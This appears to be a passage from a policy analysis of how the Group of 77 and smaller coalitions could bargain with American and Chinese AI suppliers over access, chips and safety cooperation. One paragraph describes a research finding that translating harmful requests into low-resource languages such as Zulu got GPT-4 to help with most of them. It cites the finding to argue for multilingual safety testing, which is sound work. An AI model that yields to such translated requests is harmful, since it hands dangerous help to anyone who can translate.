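The comparison with nuclear technology fits the suppliers well. The same AI can be used for medicine and for weapons, and a few governments can decide whom to trust with it, as the United States does when it licenses exports of advanced chips. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes how the US government briefly suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two Anthropic models that can find software vulnerabilities. The suspension confirmed European fears of depending on American AI. Researchers at Uppsala University (2026) warn that states controlling the leading systems could restrict services or withhold the newest capabilities from countries that adopt those systems. A promise of access would be worth little to the Group if suppliers could later make safety exceptions on their own.

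A promise of restraint would give most developing countries less bargaining power over AI than it gave some countries over nuclear weapons. Argentina, Brazil and South Korea had the skills to pursue nuclear weapons in the 1970s, so their restraint was valuable to others. Most of the Group's members could not train a frontier model in the next few years, so by promising not to, they would give up nothing and offer others almost nothing. The promise would also be harder to verify. An inspector can weigh uranium to check whether any is missing, but someone can copy a model's weights onto a few hard drives and leave the original unchanged.

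The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, shows that developing countries can win concessions when an agreement depends on their restraint. Chesterman calls it arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history. China and India stayed out at first. They used few of these chemicals but planned to make many more refrigerators, which could have undone the cuts elsewhere. In 1990 richer countries agreed to pay into a fund to help developing countries switch to substitutes, with $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined, which they both did. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply and half the seats on the fund's committee.

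The Montreal Protocol had three advantages that AI lacks: substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals were becoming available, the total cost was modest, and members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. But China and India could ask for money mainly because their own factories would otherwise have damaged the ozone layer.

### What safety cooperation could the Group sell?

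The closest equivalent in AI is a large data centre that nobody supervises. Suppose ten countries host data centres that could run a dangerous model, and each has a 2 percent chance of causing a serious incident in any year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one incident is about 18 percent. It falls to about 10 percent if five of the countries accept inspections that remove their own risk, and to 2 percent if nine do. This invented example shows why the rest of the world should want every host to take part. Countries without such a data centre have no risk of this kind to remove.

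This gives India, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates something to bargain with. In July 2025, for example, Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips, which helped Washington keep them from reaching China. Smaller members can report incidents, prosecute people who use AI for fraud or cyberattacks, and let investigators trace attacks through their networks. These contributions are useful, but a developer or an American official would probably not trade a frontier model for them.

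They might trade better information. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI asked the Security Council for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast reporting of incidents, and secure channels for warning governments and critical infrastructure operators about new vulnerabilities. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for systems that would let states evaluate frontier models, and for narrow agreements such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

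A coalition could offer incident reports and inspections of large data centres in exchange for early warnings, trained evaluators and a right to see the test results of models sold in its members' markets. AI companies would give up little, and a central bank in Accra would benefit from hearing about a software flaw before criminals exploit it. The deal would not supply compute or close the gap in capability.

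Threatening to withhold cooperation would be harder to justify. A country that stopped reporting incidents would endanger its own people and everyone else's, as Indonesia did when it stopped sharing flu viruses. The threat might also lead suppliers to distrust the country and restrict its access further.

### Would wider participation improve the rules?

Some safety problems are easier to find when more countries are involved. In 2023 researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu, and got GPT-4 to help with 79 percent of them by trying several such languages for each one. The same requests almost never worked in English. Anyone can translate a request, so the weakness created a risk everywhere, not just where those languages are spoken. The testing institutes later ran a joint exercise in ten languages, including Swahili,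 Malay and Telugu. A purely Western network would have found it harder to do this well.

Chesterman thinks the strongest argument for including developing countries may be that rules have to be global to work. Otherwise companies can move to more permissive places and criminals can shift or hide their location. He also notes that human rights law began with broad participation and shallow commitments, which became firmer over decades. That precedent favours starting with all states, but strengthening those commitments took far longer than AI developers are likely to need to build much more dangerous systems.

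Countries may also comply more readily with rules they helped to write. The evidence on AI is thin because few binding rules exist. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) studied 327 policy documents from the African Union, the G20 and two Asia-Pacific bodies. They argue that capacity-building takes the place of enforcement in these forums, since governments comply because their peers help them, not because they fear punishment. The documents can show what governments intended, but not whether they complied. Still, a regulator needs trained staff to enforce any standard, even one its government supports.

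Talks on autonomous weapons began under a UN weapons convention in 2014 and have still not produced a treaty, partly because every party can block one. This fits the usual objection that more members make rules slower and weaker, but the states without the technology were not the main obstacle. Chesterman observes that governments better able to deploy such weapons tended to be less willing to accept even non-binding commitments. Countries without frontier AI might similarly support stricter tests than the countries that host its developers.

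They could dilute the rules in other ways. The Group tends to include every member's demands, so a standard for testing models could end up with clauses on finance, technology transfer and sanctions. In Dubai, a clause of this sort was one reason the countries whose signatures the treaty most needed did not sign. Governments that want less regulation, such as Argentina's, would also have a say.

How much a coalition matters depends on who would have to follow the rule. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the support of those two governments matters far more to a rule about training or releasing frontier models than the support of the other 191. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the two have already made a narrow deal on AI incidents. President Donald Trump has called concerns about AI's risks a "hoax", according to Dunya News, and a larger vote at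 the UN seems unlikely to persuade him. However, a rule against using AI to make biological weapons requires the cooperation of every country that has a laboratory.

It therefore makes sense to separate the two kinds of work. A small technical group can develop tests for frontier models faster than 193 delegations, but it should include testers from developing countries and publish its methods. Incident reporting and bans on particular uses need as many states as possible to take part, even if that makes the text simpler. Developing countries would have less influence over the tests than DR Congo's minister asked for, but a few well-trained evaluators in Nairobi or Singapore could probably change a test more than a General Assembly resolution could.

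## Is the Group united on AI, and would a smaller coalition do better?

On 23 November 2026, a day before the Group of 77 split over Russia's AI draft, the United States agreed to let Qatar, a member of the Group, import up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the American government's new term for AI.) The Group could hardly have won this deal for Qatar, which allows it four times as many chips as the proposed UN fund could buy for all its recipients with $3 billion.

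Up to 200,000 of the chips are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate, and the other 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company, QAI. The deal sets security requirements for entering the buildings, using the chips remotely and checking customers' identities. It follows a May 2025 agreement on an economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, which includes Qatari investment in the United States.

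### What different members want

While Qatar is buying AI capacity, India wants to supply it. In April 2025 the Indian government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national language model with more than 4,000 subsidised chips. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, India's foreign minister told the General Assembly in September 2026 that AI would be "very much part of our partnership agenda with the global South". A country that hopes to export models has some reason to be wary of compulsory technology transfer, because it could one day apply to its own companies.

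Argentina's government rejects much of the Group's approach. President Javier Milei told the Assembly that government control over AI innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create", and he offered AI companies tax incentives. In October 2025 OpenAI and an Argentine firm, Sur Energy, signed a letter of intent for a data centre project that could cost up to $25 billion. Milei's position is partly ideological, but it also helps him compete for such investment.

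Many of the poorest members cannot use a large data centre yet. Only about one person in ten has electricity in Burundi, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said in July that a third of humanity was still offline (UN News' *Guterres* (2026)). Even better-off countries run short of power. In May 2026 Kenya halted a billion-dollar data centre project that would have needed a third of the country's generating capacity, according to *Who Writes AI's Rules When Someone Else Owns the Machines?*, an opinion piece published by the South African Institute of International Affairs (SAIIA).

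Trained staff are also scarce. In April 2026 South Africa's communications minister withdrew a draft national AI policy after at least six of its 67 academic references turned out to be invented. Officials had used generative AI to write it and had not checked the results. South Africa has far more researchers and civil servants than most members, so a ministry in Malawi or Chad would probably find it even harder to assess a contract with an AI company.

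The Group's members and China can all support a text that calls for skills training and fair access, but a demand that would serve all of them is harder to write. Cheap chips would help India's start-ups but not a clinic without reliable electricity. China, like the United States, would be uneasy about a binding rule on sharing models.

### China's offer

China is a supplier as well as the Group's partner. In July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, and Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026) notes that it operates outside the UN system.

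Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July. They included Brazil, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, as well as Russia, Belarus and Serbia, which are outside the Group. Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam signed at the end of the month, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, Xinhua reported. At least seven do not belong to the Group of 77, so at most 31 of the Group's 134 members had joined, counting China.

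WAICO's main functions are to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, an association of mostly ex-Soviet communications authorities. Common standards could help a small country switch between suppliers. But if Chinese engineers draft most of them, the standards could also make Chinese products the easiest to buy.

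The terms of membership matter a great deal here, and China has publicised its aims much more than the terms. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) promises "equality" and help for the global South, but does not mention voting rules, contributions or a budget. Prospective members have reason to ask about these, because China alone can block the most important decisions at the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, an earlier Chinese-led institution that opened in Beijing in 2016. Those decisions need 75 percent of the votes, and China holds about 26 percent.

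WAICO was still being set up in late 2026. China's legislature approved the founding agreement on 6 November (Xinhua), making China the first country to ratify it. A foreign ministry spokesman said the next step was to get the organisation running, with a focus on practical cooperation and training for the global South. It is too early to say what its members will gain beyond membership itself.

The Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building, which China leads with Zambia at the UN, has a longer record. *Remarks by China's Permanent Representative to the UN Ambassador Fu Cong* (Fu, 2026) lists four open meetings and three workshops in China, which brought together nearly 200 representatives of member states. That is fewer than two people for each country in the Group of 77. The workshops probably help those who attend, but they are very small relative to the shortage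 of skills. Taking part also does not commit a country to siding with China or Russia on every vote. Zambia abstained on the Russian draft in November.

China's most valuable offer comes from its companies, which publish the weights of strong models. A SAIIA author says Chinese open-weight models are now downloaded more worldwide than American ones. Malaysia built its national AI programme on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Singapore chose Alibaba's Qwen over Meta's Llama.

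The same author warns that Chinese firms have begun to hold back their best systems, and China's diplomatic position allows this. The Shanghai chair's statement supports open source while respecting "the independent choices of enterprises" and "sound intellectual property protection". Richer governments defended much the same principle against the Group's technology code in the 1980s. Members that choose China over the United States may therefore get cheaper models without any right to future ones.

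### The American offer

Under the American AI Exports Program, groups of companies put together complete packages of hardware, data, models, security and applications, and American diplomats present the approved packages to foreign buyers. The Commerce Department named the first 33 groups on 16 November 2026, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). Approved packages get priority in export-licence reviews and in referrals for government financing. A second phase, open to applications since 30 November, lets companies propose a single deal without offering every part of the package.

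The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) sets the conditions. A package's hardware should normally have at least 51 percent American content by value. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern" or be controlled by one. The programme also excludes open-weight models from such countries. The term currently means China, including Hong Kong and Macau, according to *Commerce Calls for Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, a note by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent.

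These conditions apply to what the sellers put in the package. Under them, Malaysia could still run DeepSeek's model on separate machines, but could not have it installed and supported as part of an approved package. Some buyers may also struggle to find a local partner without a Chinese majority owner.

In special cases, a foreign "national champion" may supply the main hardware or the model in a package for its home country, an exception that helps countries with strong companies of their own. An Indian or Emirati firm might qualify, but Burundi has no company that could. The packages are commercial products, not aid. Proposals need not include training for local workers, and approval guarantees neither financing nor an export licence.

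The United States is tightening its controls at the same time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule due for publication on 19 November, requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, all members of the Group of 77. The bureau cites the risk that buyers there will pass the chips on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements, so it is now easier to ship chips to an American company's data centre in São Paulo than to a Brazilian university.

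The rule applied to Singapore despite its close ties with Washington. Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates all belong to Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on the supply of chips, minerals and energy (Sputnik's *美国务院：美国启动加快AI产品供应的计划* (2026)). Qatar negotiated permission for a large number of chips, while Singapore's own companies have to apply for licences.

### Does competition between suppliers help?

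A government that can turn to a second supplier usually gets better terms from the first, because the rival offer improves its outside option. India benefited from this during the Cold War. In the 1950s it built three public steelworks, one each with Soviet, West German and British help. When the American Congress balked at financing another at Bokaro, the Soviet Union financed it instead.

The US government's programme gives members a reason to keep both American and Chinese suppliers interested. According to the International Trade Administration, a proposal generally has a stronger case when the buyer is choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. A government with a serious Chinese offer should therefore get more American attention than one without. So far, Malaysia and Singapore have been able to use Chinese models while hosting American companies'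 data centres.

AI suppliers often reward countries for taking their side. G42, an Emirati AI company with close ties to Chinese firms, agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, as Washington wanted. In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42. The Group of 77 cannot make the same trade, because it would have to promise on behalf of 134 countries, including China, to stop using Chinese technology.

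A supplier can also spend less on selective deals than on a common one. To use invented numbers, suppose 100 countries jointly ask for AI services worth $10 million each, or $1 billion in total. The supplier could instead offer $50 million each to the ten countries with the best sites or the largest markets. It would spend half as much, the ten would get five times what they had asked for, and the other 90 would get nothing. The most attractive members might therefore leave a coalition even when its request is reasonable.

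Accepting an offer may also prevent members from sharing what they get. Because the deal limits remote access, Qatar probably cannot lend its chips to whichever universities it chooses. The November rule goes further and can require a licence when a data centre supplies a lot of computing power to customers from countries under American arms embargoes, which include DR Congo and Sudan as well as China. A large shared centre in Nairobi might therefore have to treat African users differently depending on their country.

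Competition between suppliers mainly benefits the countries they least want to lose to a rival, such as Brazil, India, Indonesia and the Gulf states. For other members, the largest benefit may be open weights, which anyone can download. Competition probably weakens the Group when its members need to refuse a supplier together.

### Blocs and issue-based alliances

Amrita Narlikar, who criticised the Group's inflexibility, distinguished two kinds of coalition in *International Trade and Developing Countries* (2003). Members of a bloc share ideas and an identity, and take common positions on many subjects for years. Members of an issue-based alliance work together towards a single goal and may separate once they achieve it or fail. The Group of 77 is a bloc. The Cairns Group, which Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, Thailand and other farm exporters formed in 1986 to free agricultural trade,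 is an issue-based alliance.

A bloc struggles to give up one member's demand in exchange for another's. An issue-based alliance can make such trades more easily, but its members are less loyal to one another, so an opponent can win one over with a concession on another subject.

Three weeks before the World Trade Organization's meeting in Cancún in September 2003, developing countries formed a coalition with features of both. The European Union and the United States had published a joint proposal on agriculture that would have let them keep much of their farm support. Within a week, Brazil, India and others answered with their own proposal. Their coalition became known as the G20, but it is unrelated to the forum of large economies with the same name.

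Brazil wanted to sell more food abroad and India wanted to protect its small farmers from imports, so the two could easily have fallen out. They focused their text on richer countries' subsidies, which harmed both, and asked less of developing countries that wanted to keep tariffs. Narlikar and Diana Tussie argued a year later that the G20 had learned from earlier coalitions. It had a bloc's common identity, but worked on one subject and produced detailed technical proposals.

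The G20 survived the conference but lost members. El Salvador left during the meeting, and Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Guatemala and Peru left in the following weeks. All six were negotiating trade agreements with the United States or hoping to, and the chairman of the Senate's finance committee had warned that he would take countries' conduct at Cancún into account. The larger members stayed, partly because losing such an agreement would have hurt them less.

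The Cancún meeting ended without a deal after African and other developing countries refused to negotiate rules on investment and related subjects. In 2004 Brazil and India joined Australia, the European Union and the United States in the small group that worked out the next agreement on agriculture. Richer members agreed in principle to end farm export subsidies but did not set a final deadline until 2015. The broader round of talks never finished. By July 2008 Brazil was ready to accept a compromise, but India rejected it because it wanted stronger protection against import surges.

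So the coalition won one specific reform and a seat for its two leaders, but it did less for the poorest countries. Benin, Burkina Faso, Chad and Mali had brought their own complaint about American cotton subsidies to Cancún. They wanted compensation and a quick end to the subsidies, but got years of further discussion.

The small island states, which had none of Brazil's or India's commercial weight, formed the Alliance of Small Island States in 1990. It now has 39 members, most of which also belong to the Group of 77. They needed their own organisation because the Group also included Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters, which resisted limits on emissions. In 1994 the island states proposed that developed countries cut their emissions by 20 percent by 2005. Lawyers from a small London institute helped them draft texts, which partly made up for their lack of staff.

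At the climate conference in Berlin the next year, about 70 developing countries, with India prominent among them, sided against the oil exporters and backed the islands' call for binding emissions cuts. The resulting 1997 Kyoto Protocol required cuts averaging only about 5 percent. In 2015, an alliance between the Marshall Islands, the European Union and many others helped the islands get the aim of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees Celsius into the Paris Agreement. The islands also got an article on loss and damage, but had to accept a statement that it provided no basis for liability or compensation.

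The islands changed the treaty's goal much more than they changed the behavior of large emitters, and 2024 was the first calendar year in which warming exceeded 1.5 degrees. Still, few coalitions of such small countries have influenced a treaty so much. They shared a threat so serious that an offer on another subject was unlikely to persuade them to drop their demands. The climate talks also worked by consensus, so other governments needed their agreement.

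Both coalitions combined a shared identity with a narrow purpose, so neither fits neatly into Narlikar's distinction. On AI, the best candidates for such a coalition are countries that suffer the same specific harm, such as those with languages that models handle badly, or those whose companies have just lost easy access to chips.

### Five possible coalitions

Supporters of bargaining through the whole Group of 77 cite its numbers and fairness. The Group has enough votes to start a UN process on its own, which BRICS and the African Union do not, and it represents Burundi as well as Brazil. A common position also makes it harder for a supplier to present an offer to a few favoured countries as a service to the developing world. These are good reasons to use the Group for the UN's Panel, Dialogue and proposed fund, but weaker reasons to expect it to negotiate the terms of a cloud contract.

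BRICS takes its name from Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, and has since admitted Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. In July 2025 its leaders jointly called for the UN to be at the centre of AI governance. The SAIIA analysis argues that BRICS cannot offer a common rulebook, because its members deliberately regulate AI differently to suit their unequal capacities. It considers collective bargaining more realistic, and recommends that BRICS use its New Development Bank to finance shared compute and that members negotiate together for chips.

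The first half of the argument is convincing. Buyers do not need the same privacy law to place a joint order. The bank had approved roughly $40 billion in loans by 2025, so it already has the kind of money that the UN fund lacks. Its five founders hold equal shares, so China cannot dominate the voting. But borrowers have to repay the loans, and a data centre can go out of date before they finish repaying.

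Bargaining together for chips looks much harder. Nearly all the best chips use American technology, and American export controls are mainly meant to keep them from China, Russia and Iran, which are all in BRICS. In a joint request, BRICS members would be asking Washington to treat Brazil's order and Russia's as one. The Emirates already have their own American licences, so they would have little reason to join. India, Brazil and South Africa have had a separate forum since 2003 and might do better bargaining through it, although they would lose China's bargaining power.

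Advocates of regional cooperation point out that neighbouring countries share languages, power lines and often regulators. The SAIIA author wants to build on South Africa's public computing centre, which the country's neighbours already share. In Latin America, more than 30 institutions are contributing to LatAm-GPT, a language model coordinated by Chile's national AI centre. According to Sharma and Munga, contributors license their data for agreed uses but keep ownership of it. The partners have gathered more than eight terabytes this way without a treaty.

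The African Union has 55 members, and African governments have already shown with the UN tax convention that they can start a negotiation together. An African declaration on AI, issued in Kigali in April 2025, called for a $60 billion fund, but raising the money would be much harder. Older projects also had management problems. Sharma and Munga describe delays and confusion over responsibilities in an Indian network linking African universities and hospitals. SAIIA's author notes that a locally owned data centre still depends on foreign chips and expertise.

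A few countries with the same problem can agree quickly on specific demands. The five countries named in the November chip rule, for example, could ask the United States to extend the exemption for American companies to their own universities and approved local firms. In return, they could offer joint customs checks, records of where chips go and inspections of large data centres, which would address Washington's stated worry about diversion. Comments on the rule are due within 60 days of publication, by about 18 January 2027.

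This coalition would have something to offer, but it could break up easily. The five compete for data centres, and Singapore might hope to use its place in Pax Silica to get an exemption for itself. After Cancún, Washington weakened the G20 without defeating the whole group. The bureau has also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face further licence requirements or import restrictions, so a public campaign carries some risk.

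Developing countries could ally with middle powers in the North, such as Canada, France and South Korea, which also depend heavily on American AI. Supporters say these countries share an interest with India, Brazil or Kenya in secure supply and in rules that the two leading powers do not write alone. In September 2026 South Korea's president proposed a Global AI Hub so that no country would be excluded from AI's basic benefits. That month, Australia, Barbados, Brazil, Canada, India, Kenya and the European Union signed a declaration on UN reform, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. The declaration was not mainly about AI, but it suggests that such alliances form readily.

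These partners control technology that the Group lacks. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean firms make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need. But the Netherlands and Japan joined American restrictions on chip equipment for China in 2023, and Australia, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom are in Pax Silica. They are unlikely to use their chip industries against the United States on Kenya's behalf. They would probably support requests for safety information or continuity of service more readily than a demand for technology transfer.

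| Coalition | Unity | Leverage | Who is left out? | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole Group of 77 | Strong on general aims, weak once a demand has a cost | Votes, and consent where a forum needs consensus | No member formally, though larger missions do most of the work | Slow |
| BRICS | Weak on chips, better on loans | Large markets and a bank | Most of the poorest countries | Moderate for loans |
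| Regional pool | Fairly strong, apart from rivalry over the site | Modest, but it reduces dependence | Other regions | Years to build, less for data |
| Small coalition on one issue | Strongest if members share a specific harm | Depends on what they can offer or withhold | Countries without that problem | Fastest |
| Alliance with northern middle powers | Good on safety and supply, poor on technology transfer | Potentially the most, if partners are willing to use it | Often the poorest | Quick for declarations, slower for commitments |

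These ratings are judgements, and the rows can overlap. For example, a regional pool could buy services jointly and then invite countries from other regions to use the same contract. A smaller coalition would probably do better than the whole Group on most specific requests to companies or suppliers' governments, because its members could agree on what to give up. The Group remains better at setting up UN bodies and at pressing for money meant for every poor country.

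The poorest members have the most to lose if negotiations move to smaller groups. Burkina Faso could at least take its cotton complaint to the WTO, which makes decisions by consensus, but it would have no place in a private negotiation between an AI company and ten larger buyers. An open-entry clause would help by letting any developing country join a contract later at the same price and with the same guarantees. Companies might accept this for AI services, which cost little to extend to small customers, but they would be more reluctant to accept it for chips. The larger members would also have to ask for the clause, and may have to accept slightly worse terms to get it.
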